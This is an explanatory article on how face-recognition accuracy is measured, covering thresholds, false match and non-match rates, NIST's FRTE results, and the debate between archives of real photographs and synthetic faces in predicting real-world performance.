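# How far face-recognition tests on synthetic faces and under controlled conditions predict results for real users

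## How face recognition reaches a decision and how it is tested

Face recognition is software that compares images of faces to judge whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock a phone, pass through an automatic airport gate, or open a bank account from home by photographing an identity document and then themselves. Police use it to search collections of photographs for an unknown suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) points out that the term sometimes also covers programs that count faces or estimate a person's age. Those programs do not identify anyone, and they make different kinds of errors.

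Before an organisation relies on such a system, it wants to know how often the system will be wrong. Testers cannot measure this on future users, so they use stand-ins: stored photographs of other people, computer-generated images of people who do not exist (synthetic faces), or volunteers in a laboratory. The real users have different faces, older phones, worse light and slower connections. Whether a test result holds for them depends on what the test measured, and understanding that requires knowing how the software decides whether two pictures show the same person.

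### From two images to one number

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) splits a recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face and usually rotates, crops and shrinks it to a standard size. A feature extractor, nowadays a neural network, turns the cropped picture into a list of numbers called a template or embedding. A comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the faces are.

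Face recognition discards most of the original picture before reaching a decision. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives typical sizes at each stage: about two million pixel values in a surveillance scene, 12,544 pixels in the aligned face (a square of 112 by 112), 512 numbers in the embedding, and one score at the end. Single hairs and skin pores aren't visible in a face 112 pixels across, which is probably why good focus and exposure help these systems more than extra megapixels do.

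Developers train the network on photographs labelled with the name of the person in each. Training adjusts the network until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones, whatever the pose, light or expression. The National Academies note that developers rarely train on images from the place where a customer will install the system, so the training images often differ from those the system processes in use.

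Comparing two templates is the simple part. The usual measure, according to *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026), is cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are the two embeddings, the score is

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The same paper allows for scores that vary with image quality or age group as well as with identity, and much of the trouble with carrying test results over to real use starts there.

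Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, and no standard governs what the values mean. The National Academies list ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can come from photographs of two different people or from a sharp passport photograph and a badly focused snapshot of the same person.

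### Thresholds and the two errors

The owner of the system picks a threshold, often on the supplier's advice, and the system declares a match when the score is at or above that threshold.

Testers measure a face-recognition system's accuracy using two kinds of image pairs. A genuine pair contains two images of the same person, and an impostor pair contains images of two different people, whether or not either is trying to deceive anyone. At a given threshold, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs it wrongly rejects.

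In an invented example, five genuine pairs score 0.91, 0.84, 0.72, 0.58 and 0.47, and five impostor pairs score 0.63, 0.52, 0.38, 0.24 and 0.11.

| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | 0% | 0.63, 0.52 | 40% |
| 0.55 | 0.47 | 20% | 0.63 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.58, 0.47 | 40% | none | 0% |

No threshold gets all ten right, because the lowest genuine scores are below the highest impostor scores. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. Either error rate therefore means little without the other at the same threshold. Evaluators usually compare algorithms by setting each one's threshold to give the same FMR, say 1 in 10,000, and then comparing their FNMRs.

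Real systems work at much lower FMRs than those in the table. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, cites requirements that cap the FMR at 0.01%. These come from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, and NIST, the US standards institute, which also runs the best-known programme of face-recognition tests. The paper reports that state-of-the-art systems reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at that FMR.

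At such a low rate, only the highest-scoring impostor pairs affect where the threshold goes. With a million impostor pairs and a permitted FMR of 0.01%, the threshold sits near the hundredth-highest score, and the other 999,900 pairs don't affect it as long as they score lower. The few pairs at the top are called the impostor tail. A small test may not contain one. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known set of photographs from the web, has 3,000 impostor pairs, so an FMR of 0.01% corresponds to 0.3 of a pair. *Position* reports its main results at an FMR of 1% for that reason.

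The threshold also depends on which people produce the highest impostor scores. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026), which covers image matching in general but not faces, describes the standard way to set a threshold: score every impostor pair in a labelled calibration set and take a quantile of the scores, often with a confidence bound that treats the pairs as independent. The pairs are not independent, because each person appears in many of them. A thousand people with one photograph each yield 499,500 impostor pairs, and each person appears in 999. Someone whose face resembles many others can therefore account for much of the high-scoring tail, and so can relatives. The international standard for biometric tests, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), warns that identical twins, at three or four in every thousand births, may push the FMR of a working system above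 the figure from a test that left them out.

### Checking one face or searching many

Everything so far concerns verification, or one-to-one comparison, in which a person claims an identity and the system checks the new picture against one stored reference. In identification, or one-to-many search, the person claims no identity, so the system compares the new picture with a gallery of enrolled people and returns any who score high enough.

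A search gives chance many more openings. Suppose that each comparison with a stranger has the same independent probability of a false match, namely the FMR. The probability that a gallery of N strangers yields no false match is (1 − FMR)^N, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

At an FMR of 0.01%, a search for someone who is not in a gallery of 100 people produces a false alarm about 1% of the time. This rises to 9.5% with 1,000 people in the gallery and 63% with 10,000. With 100,000, a false alarm is almost certain, and the average search returns ten wrong candidates. To get back to 1% with 10,000 people enrolled, the system's owner needs an FMR of about one in a million and has to accept the FNMR that comes with the higher threshold.

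The formula assumes independence, which does not hold for related or similar-looking people. ISO/IEC still found it roughly right for one face-recognition system with galleries from 16,000 to 691,282 people. The formula can fail for algorithms that use a shortcut search instead of comparing the new picture with every reference. For some of these, the false-alarm rate stays level as the gallery grows, but the algorithm misses more matches.

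The threshold need not rise very fast as the gallery grows. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributes the higher scores in larger galleries to the greater number of similar people in them. The National Academies compare the effect to looking for tall people, where the tallest of 10,000 is taller than the tallest of 1,000, though not by much. But when one twin is in the gallery and the other walks past the camera, current algorithms produce a false alarm at nearly any usable threshold.

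Some searches do not rely on a threshold. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings that an operator can generally adjust, the number of top candidates and the threshold. In criminal investigations, operators usually set the threshold to zero and an officer looks through the top candidates. The software then returns candidates even when the suspect is not in the gallery, so its false-alarm rate before the officer's review is 100%. Because the accuracy of the search depends on the officer as well as the algorithm, it cannot be described by an FMR from a one-to-one test.

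### Three kinds of evaluation

FMR and FNMR describe pairs of images that already exist and that the software can read. Users also fail earlier than that. The camera may never get a usable picture, or the software may find no face in it. For a system that allows one attempt, ISO/IEC gives the false rejection rate as

FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR),

where FTAR, the failure-to-acquire rate, is the share of attempts that produce nothing to compare. If 5% of attempts fail in this way and the FNMR is 2%, the system turns away 6.9% of rightful users, more than three times what the matching figure suggests. A remote identity check adds an inspection of the document and a liveness check, which looks for signs that a real person and not a printed photograph is in front of the camera. Either can reject someone whose face would have matched. The share of legitimate users who fail for any of these reasons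 is the end-to-end false rejection rate.

Retries help, but less than they would if attempts were independent. If each attempt had an independent 6.9% chance of failing, three attempts would leave about one user in 3,000 locked out. However, a user whose first attempt failed because the room was dark is still in that room for the second, so ISO/IEC calls for testers to measure multi-attempt rates directly.

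Which of these failures a test can register depends on its type. ISO/IEC distinguishes three, which differ mainly in what the tester holds fixed:

| | Technology evaluation | Scenario evaluation | Operational evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | An algorithm | A whole system | A whole system |
| People | Those in a stored set of images | A recruited test crew | The actual users |
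| Surroundings | Fixed once the images exist | A model of the intended use, which the tester controls or records | The actual site, with little control |
| Behaviour | Fixed in the images, with no response to the result | Mostly under the tester's control | Free |
| Same result on repetition | Yes | Only as far as the tester can recreate the scenario | No |
| True identities | Known, apart from labelling mistakes | Known, apart from mistakes and misuse | Often uncertain |

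A technology evaluation gives every algorithm the same archived images, so a difference in the results comes from the algorithms. But it tests the software separately from the camera. In a working system, the quality check may reject a blurred picture and prompt the user for another, which an archive cannot supply. Such tests can therefore misstate the performance of complete systems, and ISO/IEC adds that they may favour some systems over others. Tests on synthetic faces are also technology evaluations, since the algorithm processes a fixed set of images.

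In a scenario evaluation, people sit or stand in front of the equipment and each system takes its own pictures, so no two systems receive exactly the same input. Volunteers who have practised on one system may do better or worse on the next, so testers should randomize the order in which volunteers use the systems. Scenario evaluations can also take place outside a laboratory. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, call their study a scenario evaluation, although participants took the pictures with their own phones in their own surroundings.

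An operational evaluation tests real users in the real setting, but the testers have little control over conditions. They also have difficulty establishing who each user really was. If a stranger gets through a gate using someone else's card, the log records an ordinary success. Many installed systems also record only decisions, not similarity scores.

### What has to match

A domain shift is a difference between the images or people in a test and those in real use. The ten scores above show how such a shift can change the error rates. If the users' rooms are dimmer than the test room and every genuine score drops by 0.10, the system rejects two genuine pairs instead of one at the threshold of 0.55, and the FNMR doubles to 40% with no change to the software. If instead the users resemble each other more than the test subjects did and every impostor score rises by 0.05, the impostor pair at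 0.52 moves to 0.57, above the threshold, and the FMR doubles.

eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from the EU agency that runs large border and justice databases, wants test data to resemble operational data in image quality, demographics, capture setup and environment. ISO/IEC's much longer list of influences adds how users behave and how the owner configures the system. Together they come down to four things.

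The people in a test have to match the target population, meaning those who will use the system or be subject to it. Volunteers often do not match it. People with disabilities tend to be scarce among them, so a test may not reveal that a camera at a fixed height misses wheelchair users. False matches depend on the mix of people as well as on each individual. ISO/IEC notes that false match rates are sometimes much higher between people born in the same country than between people from distant countries, so testing on an archive of faces from all over the world can understate the false match rate of a system that will serve a single country.

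Capture conditions include the light, the background, the camera, any dirt on its lens, the connection that carries the image, and the time since enrolment. The National Academies describe a test in which NIST placed a photograph of the convicted Boston Marathon bomber among 12 million police portraits and searched for him with pictures from the time of the attack. Every algorithm found him from one somewhat blurred picture, but none found him from another that combined blur, shadow and a view from above, although both searches used the same software and the same set of portraits.

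Users' behaviour changes with practice, motivation and feedback. Someone who unlocks a phone forty times a day has learned how to hold it, while a traveller may use a border gate only twice a year. First attempts are probably the most likely to fail, so testing with people on their tenth try can overstate how well a system will work for new users.

The system and its settings come last: the software version, the threshold, the number of attempts, the size of the gallery, and the strictness of the quality check. The quality check is easy to overlook. A stricter check can lower both FMR and FNMR because it keeps poor pictures from reaching the comparator, but more people then fail to get any picture accepted. A supplier can therefore improve its matching figures without increasing the number of users who get through.

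No affordable test gets all four right, and people who run or commission tests disagree about what to sacrifice. Some put most trust in large archives of real photographs, which give every algorithm the same task and can hold enough impostor pairs to show the tail of the score distribution. eu-LISA's brief still strongly recommends real operational data over synthetic data for measuring accuracy. Supporters of synthetic faces reply that such archives are hard to assemble lawfully and uneven in whom they include, whereas a generator can produce as many invented people as a test needs and vary one condition at a time. Others prefer tests in which people operate the whole system, because users can fail at steps that no archive contains. Fatima and colleagues regard algorithm tests as an important first phase that should be accompanied by end-to-end testing. These groups disagree about which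 test results carry over to real use. The algorithm that ranks first in a test may not rank first among real users, and its error rates may stay the same or multiply. A threshold set on one group of faces may let in too many strangers from another. Gaps between demographic groups, and losses of accuracy in poor light or with a cheap camera, may also differ in size between the test and real use.

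## The case for testing on large archives of real photographs

People who put most trust in stored photographs argue that false matches are too rare to measure with a small group of volunteers. Suppose a system may falsely match at most one in a million pairs of different people. A laboratory with 500 volunteers can form 124,750 such pairs, so a system that just meets the requirement would produce about an eighth of a false match on average. The laboratory would most likely see none, even if the system's false match rate were three times the limit. A government archive can supply tens of millions of these pairs, and comparing them takes only some computing time.

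With an archive, testers can also give every supplier the same task and run next year's software on the same pictures. In a March 2026 policy brief, eu-LISA and four other EU bodies, including the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex, argued for regular technology evaluations. An authority buying a system can use the results to rank suppliers and set requirements that the better ones can meet. A trial at a working border post needs its own design, staff and equipment, so an outside laboratory could hardly repeat one every few months for every supplier.

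eu-LISA also wants someone other than the seller to do the testing. Suppliers usually test only their own product, often on images they do not disclose, and they can pick a flattering threshold. Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, a survey of face datasets, give an example. After researchers published poor results for Amazon's software on some demographic groups, Amazon tested it again at a higher threshold and reported better figures, although its police customers were using the much lower default.

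### How NIST runs its evaluation

Most governments look to NIST's test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). It replaced the Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2023, when NIST moved the analysis of face images into a separate programme, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. Companies and universities submit software that fits a public programming interface, and NIST runs it on photographs that it does not release to the public. Developers therefore cannot train on the test images, although they can with sets published on the web. They may submit every three months, and the one-to-one results table listed 451 developers in October 2026, with one algorithm each.

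Those figures come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a supplier's summary of NIST's table, which also describes the four sets of photographs:

- Visa photographs are sharp frontal portraits of more than 100,000 applicants from over 100 countries, children included. Some are scans of paper prints.
- Mugshots are police portraits of more than a million adults in the United States.
- Border photographs come from webcams that officers point at travellers, often in a hurry and sometimes against a bright background. The eyes are 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 113 in the mugshots.
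- Kiosk photographs come from unattended machines. Many faces tilt downwards, some are partly out of the frame, and other people appear in the background.

Grother, Ngan and Hom (2025) report in *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* that the mugshot trial has used 1,251,122 genuine and 93,070,400 impostor comparisons since 2018, with photographs of 465,352 people. For the impostor comparisons, NIST pairs only people of the same sex, which makes the test harder than random pairing would.

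NIST sets each algorithm's threshold in the standard way, as a quantile of its impostor scores. At a false match rate of 0.001%, about 930 of the 93 million impostor pairs reach the threshold, and at one in a million, about 93 do. In one comparison by Grother and colleagues, the thresholds for four algorithms ranged from 0.349 to 3,682.528.

Developers cannot improve their matching figures in NIST's test by using a stricter quality check to refuse difficult pictures. If the software fails to produce a template, NIST treats every comparison with that picture as a low score, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*. The failure then counts as a rejection of the genuine user.

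### The results in 2026

Neurotechnology's summary gives these results as of 19 October 2026:

| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 0.001% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa with border | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, head turned by 45° or more | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
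| Border with border | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border with kiosk | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithm for visa and border photographs rejects about one genuine pair in 700. For border and kiosk photographs, the best algorithm rejects one in 30 and the median algorithm about one in eight, even though NIST allows ten times as many false matches in that test. A buyer looking for a single error rate for modern face recognition could therefore find figures as different as 0.14% and 13% in the same table, depending on the algorithm and the type of photograph.

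The most accurate algorithms differ very little. Neurotechnology's algorithm has an FNMR of 0.22% on mugshots, against 0.20% for the leader. That is a measurable gap of about 250 pairs in a trial with 1.25 million genuine pairs, but in a test with only 1,000, each algorithm would reject about two.

The ranking of the algorithms also changes with the image set. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that different developers led on different sets. An algorithm from the American company ROC came fourth on mugshots in March but fourteenth on visa and border photographs with the head turned, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The differences are larger further down the ranking, where one algorithm came 178th for visa and border photographs and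 131st for border and kiosk photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

The overall leader depends on how NIST sorts the table. In 2020 NIST added up each algorithm's ranks on four image sets to reward accuracy across all of them. By April 2025 it sorted by the visa and border result alone. Brendan Klare of ROC complained about this at NIST's conference that month. In his slides, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), he counted only two suppliers in the top ten on every set. One of them had the second-lowest average error rate but was fifth in the table.

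Repeated testing on the same images also allowed Klare to measure progress. He compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Errors had fallen by a factor of more than 3 on turned heads, about 1.5 on visa and border photographs and 1.3 on kiosk photographs, but had hardly fallen on mugshots. Klare suspects that many of the remaining mugshot errors involve identical twins, bad pictures or wrong labels. Wrong labels have affected results before. When NIST switched to a mugshot set with more reliable names in 2019, the measured FNMRs fell substantially. Replacing an archive that is no longer useful improves the test, but new results can't then be compared with earlier ones.

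### From one-to-one results to every other use

Klare made a stronger claim than most supporters of archives. He thought the most important thing about an algorithm was its trade-off between false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) in one-to-one comparisons, because performance there can generalise to nearly every use.

Searching a database or checking for duplicate passports is in effect a long series of one-to-one comparisons, so an algorithm that separates genuine pairs from impostors well should do well at both. NIST seems to accept a modest version of this argument. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that newcomers to its one-to-many test must first reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) describes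 a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, that rose rapidly in the one-to-many table after a strong one-to-one debut.

But a minimum standard only keeps out weak algorithms. Among strong ones, the two tests agree less well. Klare pointed out that the ten best algorithms on mugshots differ far more in searches than in one-to-one comparisons. He attributes this to the one-to-one test stopping at FMRs that are too high, and he would like results at one in ten million and one in 100 million. The largest gallery in NIST's search test holds 12 million people, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier that took first place there. At an FMR of one in a million, a search for a stranger in that gallery would return 12 wrong people on average. At one in 100 million, it would return a wrong person about once in eight searches. Even this archive is too small to test algorithms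 at that rate, because its 93 million impostor pairs would contain only about one false match, and the threshold would depend on that single pair.

Klare's argument also holds better when the task changes than when the pictures change. He asked which supplier was best at matching phone selfies to identity cards, as remote identity checks require, and answered that no one knew, because no continuing public test covered it. He suggested that the visa and border result might serve as an approximation, but an officer's webcam and a customer's phone produce different pictures, and the ranking of algorithms changes from one NIST image set to another.

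### Who is in the archive

A photo archive contains only people whom someone had a reason to photograph. Raji and Fried traced how this affected 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, which held 145 million images of 17.7 million people. The earliest researchers hired models and photographers. From 1993 to 1996, the US government paid for 15 photo sessions, all with the same setup, which produced FERET, a dataset of 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Labeled Faces in the Wild (2007) used photos from the web instead, as did many later datasets. These had more varied poses and lighting, but their makers could no longer keep track of who was in them, and the faces tended to be those familiar from Western media. After 2014, web datasets grew to supply the millions of images that neural networks required.

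Government archives have their own biases. Mugshots show people the police arrested, and visa files show people who wanted to travel and could apply. An early NIST test used the visa archive for Mexican visitors to the United States. One such NIST collection accounts for 14.4 million of the 17.7 million people counted in Raji and Fried's survey.

A mismatch would matter less if testers knew its size and could correct for it. Most cannot, because only some datasets describe the demographics of the people in them, and far fewer give exact numbers. Raji and Fried did find NIST's reports unusually thorough about where the images came from.

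They began their survey because face recognition did well on benchmarks but failed in public. NIST had announced a failure rate of 0.2%, while 96% of the identifications in eight London trials were wrong. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the share of alerts that are wrong depends partly on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If a camera scans 24,000 innocent passers-by and wrongly flags one in 1,000, and also flags the one wanted person in the crowd, 24 of its 25 alerts (96%) are wrong. The London result therefore does not prove that the algorithm performed worse in the street than in the archive, but it does show that an archive result is of little use for predicting what share of alerts will be false unless someone also knows how many wanted people will walk past.

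eu-LISA's answer to the problem of unsuitable faces is a better archive. European authorities rely mainly on NIST, which designs its tests around the needs of American agencies such as the FBI and the border service. NIST might also stop publishing its results abroad. eu-LISA therefore proposes a common European repository that reflects the people and uses that European authorities deal with, in a secure data centre and large enough for statistically sound results.

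The easiest source would be the EU's own border, visa and police databases. Before the EU's new Entry/Exit System for travellers went into operation, eu-LISA and the European Commission's research centre tested the system's matching service on close to 500,000 records from the visa database. The European Data Protection Supervisor approved the test, having concluded that neither synthetic data nor a supplier's own figures would give enough assurance against bias. eu-LISA says synthetic faces have shown early promise as a complement to real ones, but for now it would use them to measure properties such as speed and use real operational data to measure accuracy.

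The law is the main obstacle. EU rules generally allow an authority to use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them, and most of these databases have no clear legal basis for testing. eu-LISA also concedes that the databases it proposes to use for the repository mostly reflect border control, and that other uses would need different pictures. It runs those databases, so it has a stake in the plan, though it is hard to think of a body without such a stake that could supply comparable images.

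### Pictures that somebody kept

The other main objection to archives is that they contain only pictures that somebody took and kept. A visa photograph is on file because an official accepted it, whereas a system in use must process whatever images it receives. The version of the software that NIST ranked may also differ from the one a customer receives, because NIST accepts algorithms that are not on sale or in use anywhere.

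Supporters of archives reply that operational pictures differ greatly from studio portraits. Nobody posed the travellers at the kiosks or corrected the light. Even among the mugshots, a standard face detector found no face in 1,114 of 465,352 pictures. In 2019 NIST added webcam photographs from the border, which have awkward poses and poor lighting. The high error rates on kiosk photographs show that the test is difficult. On this view, the method is sound, and an archive that lacks some kind of bad picture needs more pictures of that kind.

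Tests on archives of real photographs can account for bad pictures only if a camera saved them. A traveller who could not get her face into the frame and went to an officer instead may have left no picture, in which case no algorithm's false non-match rate (FNMR) would include her.

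## The case for testing on synthetic faces

Supporters of testing on synthetic faces cite privacy law, gaps in archives of real photographs, and the ability to change one condition in a picture while keeping the rest the same.

### Privacy and missing pictures

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, puts biometric data in a specially protected category. According to Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023) in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, a laboratory using such data must qualify for one of the law's exemptions, keep records of what it does with the data and assess the effect on people's privacy, and it commonly needs approval from an ethics committee too.

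Researchers built many of the large face datasets from web photographs without asking the people pictured, and have since withdrawn many of these datasets. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 well-known training collections, 13 of which had been public. Ten of those 13 were no longer available from their original source. Copies still circulate, but two leading conferences now caution against using withdrawn data. Test photographs raise the same legal concerns. A laboratory could publish a test set of synthetic faces for anyone to use, which NIST cannot do with its mugshots and visa photographs. Developers might then train on the published faces, but the laboratory could generate new ones.

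Sometimes the pictures a test needs do not exist. Boutros and colleagues mention that some authorities, such as those that issue visas, hold only one photograph of each person. Without genuine pairs, they cannot measure an FNMR on their own records. A generator could make a second picture of each applicant, but that picture would show a real person, so the privacy advantage would disappear.

Boutros and colleagues also suggest using random invented faces when a test needs a huge number of impostor pairs. One picture each of 100,000 invented people gives about five billion pairs. At an FMR of one in 100 million, these pairs would produce about 50 false matches, compared with about one from NIST's 93 million mugshot pairs. This calculation is only useful if invented people resemble one another about as often as real people do.

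Test volunteers tend to come from the area around the laboratory, as Blümel, Schulz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Resilience in Biometric Research*. Their own 182 volunteers were mostly students and staff of a German university. A tester who generates synthetic faces can choose the demographic mix. For *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues wrote text prompts for seven age bands, four ethnic groups and two sexes, and generated 200 faces for each of the 56 combinations, or 11,200 in all. These images were for training, but a tester could balance a test set in the same way. Synthetic images can also cover situations missing from photo archives. When people began wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST resorted to synthetic data, according to a 2025 review by Borsukiewicz and colleagues.

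### Changing one thing at a time

NIST's border photographs differ from its mugshots in camera, lighting, pose and the people shown. If an algorithm makes more errors on the border photographs, a tester cannot easily tell which difference caused the extra errors.

In 2003, Orlans, Piszcz and Chavez of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, tried to isolate such causes with computer-rendered heads. Their paper, *Parametrically Controlled Synthetic Imagery Experiment for Face Recognition Testing*, addressed a gap in a government test on real photographs. That test had found recognition stable when the head turned by less than 25° and much worse beyond 45°, but it had used only five angles, so it showed little about what happened in between. The MITRE team designed 100 random heads in a modelling program and rendered each one in one-degree steps from 60° on one side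 to 60° on the other. This made 12,100 pictures, with only the angle changing between pictures of the same head.

The team then ran a commercial product on the 50 heads that it had processed best. At the vendor's recommended threshold, the product stopped recognising them after a turn of five to eight degrees, well short of 25. Orlans and colleagues tested only one product, so the artificial faces may not account for the whole discrepancy. But the product did have trouble with the pictures. It enrolled 90.2% of faces against a grey background and 97.7% against black, and it often misplaced the eyes. The heads were bald, with unnaturally abrupt edges. Marking the eyes by hand did not change the pose result. The experiment measured the effect of head angle in far more detail than the government test had, but the angle at which recognition failed was probably wrong for real people. The team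 warned that nobody had yet shown that a large set of such heads represented a natural population.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) applies the same idea to groups of people. The study tested programs that classify faces rather than recognise people. It used sets of generated faces that differed only in the attributes of interest, and human judges checked the images. An ordinary comparison of photographs had linked skin colour to errors, but the matched faces showed no significant effect. Testers can also use this method to measure bias against groups that are rare in archives. The causal conclusion depends on the generator having changed nothing else along with the attribute.

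### What a substitute must achieve

Researchers proposed replacing real test sets with artificial ones before today's generators existed. *Study on Synthetic Face Database for Performance Evaluation* (Sumi, Liu and Matsuyama, 2006) describes a method that combines pairs and triples of similar faces from a real database to make new ones. The method was designed to preserve the distribution of distances between faces, so that a test on the new set would give the same result as one on the original.

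Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, credit that work with three requirements for a substitute dataset:

- Privacy: no image represents a real person.
- Precision: an algorithm gets the same results on the substitute as on the real dataset.
- Universality: precision holds for every algorithm under test.

Privacy and precision conflict, since the most precise substitute would be a copy of the real photographs. Universality matters most to a buyer comparing suppliers. If the synthetic faces double one algorithm's FNMR and leave another's unchanged, the worse algorithm may rank higher. Nobody can test every algorithm, so evidence of universality is always incomplete. Colbois and colleagues tested six systems and said that this only partially addressed the requirement.

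### How generators make a face

In 3D rendering, software builds a model of a head, covers it with skin and hair, and computes how it would look to a given camera in a given light. Blümel and colleagues used character-creation tools from the games industry, one of which has several hundred parameters for face shape. The tester sets the pose and light and so knows their exact values, and can keep the person the same across images by reusing the head model.

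The difficulty is making synthetic faces realistic. To measure realism, Blümel and colleagues photographed volunteers with 13 cameras at once, built digital doubles of some of them, and compared the doubles with real photographs. Face-recognition software usually gave two real photographs of the same person a similarity score above 0.9. Early doubles scored between 0.5 and 0.8 against the person they portrayed, while a later one scored only about 0.06 below a real photograph. Still, at a threshold of 0.9 the software rejected 26% of 115 same-person pairs that included a double, though some of the photographs showed the face from a steep angle.

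A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained on photographs of faces. One neural network turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, while another classifies pictures as real or generated. Training improves both until the generated pictures look convincing. Each new random list then yields a new face. A test also needs several pictures of the same person, which the tester can get by changing the list slightly in a chosen direction, a technique called latent editing.

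A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. To get several pictures of the same person, developers guide the model with an embedding from an existing face recogniser, which has become standard practice according to *SteerFace* (2026). Korshunov and colleagues used a text-to-image model to draw one face from each prompt, then used a second model to produce 8 to 32 pictures from that face's embedding, with other poses, expressions and lighting. Prompts give looser control than rendering does. The researchers could specify a smartphone picture or low light, but not a particular lens or a measured brightness.

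### Building Syn-Multi-PIE

Multi-PIE is a set of laboratory photographs with labels for pose, lighting and expression. Colbois and colleagues built an artificial counterpart, Syn-Multi-PIE, with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN2 converts its random list into another list, *w*, and draws the face from that. Among these *w* lists, a flat boundary can usually separate faces with opposite attributes, such as light from the left and light from the right. The construction uses such boundaries as follows:

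1. For each Multi-PIE photograph, a program searches for the *w* whose picture looks most like it.
2. A simple classifier finds the boundary between the lists for left-lit and right-lit faces. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, a vector *n* of length 1, becomes the editing direction for light. The same procedure gives directions for pose and for each change of expression.
3. The program records how far the real photographs lie from the boundary on average. The larger of the averages for the two sides, *D*, sets the limit for later edits.
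4. StyleGAN2 draws a random new face, and the program neutralises it. For light and pose, it moves the face onto the boundary: *w*₀ = *w* − (*w* · *n*)*n*. It also pushes the expression from smiling towards neutral.
5. An existing recogniser computes the embedding of the neutral face. If it lies too close to that of any face already accepted, the program discards the newcomer and draws another.
6. The program makes the variations *w*₀ + *dn*, with *d* running in even steps from −*D* to *D*.

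Suppose *w* · *n* is 1.5 for a new face, which means the light comes somewhat from one side. Subtracting 1.5*n* from *w* makes the light frontal. If *D* is 4 and the tester wants five pictures, *d* takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.

With earlier editing methods, a person had to judge how much they could change each face before it stopped looking real or turned into someone else. Step 3 sets this limit from real photographs instead, so the whole process is automatic and can generate more than 10,000 synthetic people. When Colbois and colleagues compared 64 of these synthetic people with 64 real people, most, but not all, error rates were similar.

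### Where invented faces differ from real ones

A face generator may produce poor images of groups or poses that were rare in its training photographs. StyleGAN2, for example, mostly produces neutral or smiling faces and has trouble with heads turned far from the camera, probably because its training photographs include few of them.

Training generators on real photographs also weakens the privacy argument. Many were trained on CASIA-WebFace, which contains nearly 500,000 pictures that its makers collected from the film site IMDb without the subjects' consent. In a 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues searched that dataset for lookalikes of synthetic people and found signs that three generated sets had reproduced real identities. Microsoft avoided the problem with DigiFace-1M, a rendered set based on 511 scans of people who had consented, but the faces look unnatural.

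Editing can also change who a face appears to be. The edited image keeps its original identity label, so if an algorithm rejects a pair that includes it, the tester counts a false non-match even though the algorithm may have been right. Colbois and colleagues looked at the worst rejections and thought that some pose edits had changed the face's identity. On average, though, expression edits seemed to be the problem. They lowered the scores of genuine pairs in all four neural-network systems, while genuine pairs with edited light or pose scored at least as high as genuine pairs of real faces.

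Colbois and colleagues concluded that only human judges could settle whether two generated faces show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) describes a test set that relied on human judges, because a generated face has no true identity to look up. Labelling its 10,200 faces and 48,000 pairs took 555,000 annotations. A test at a very low false match rate (FMR) needs many millions of pairs, far too many to label this way.

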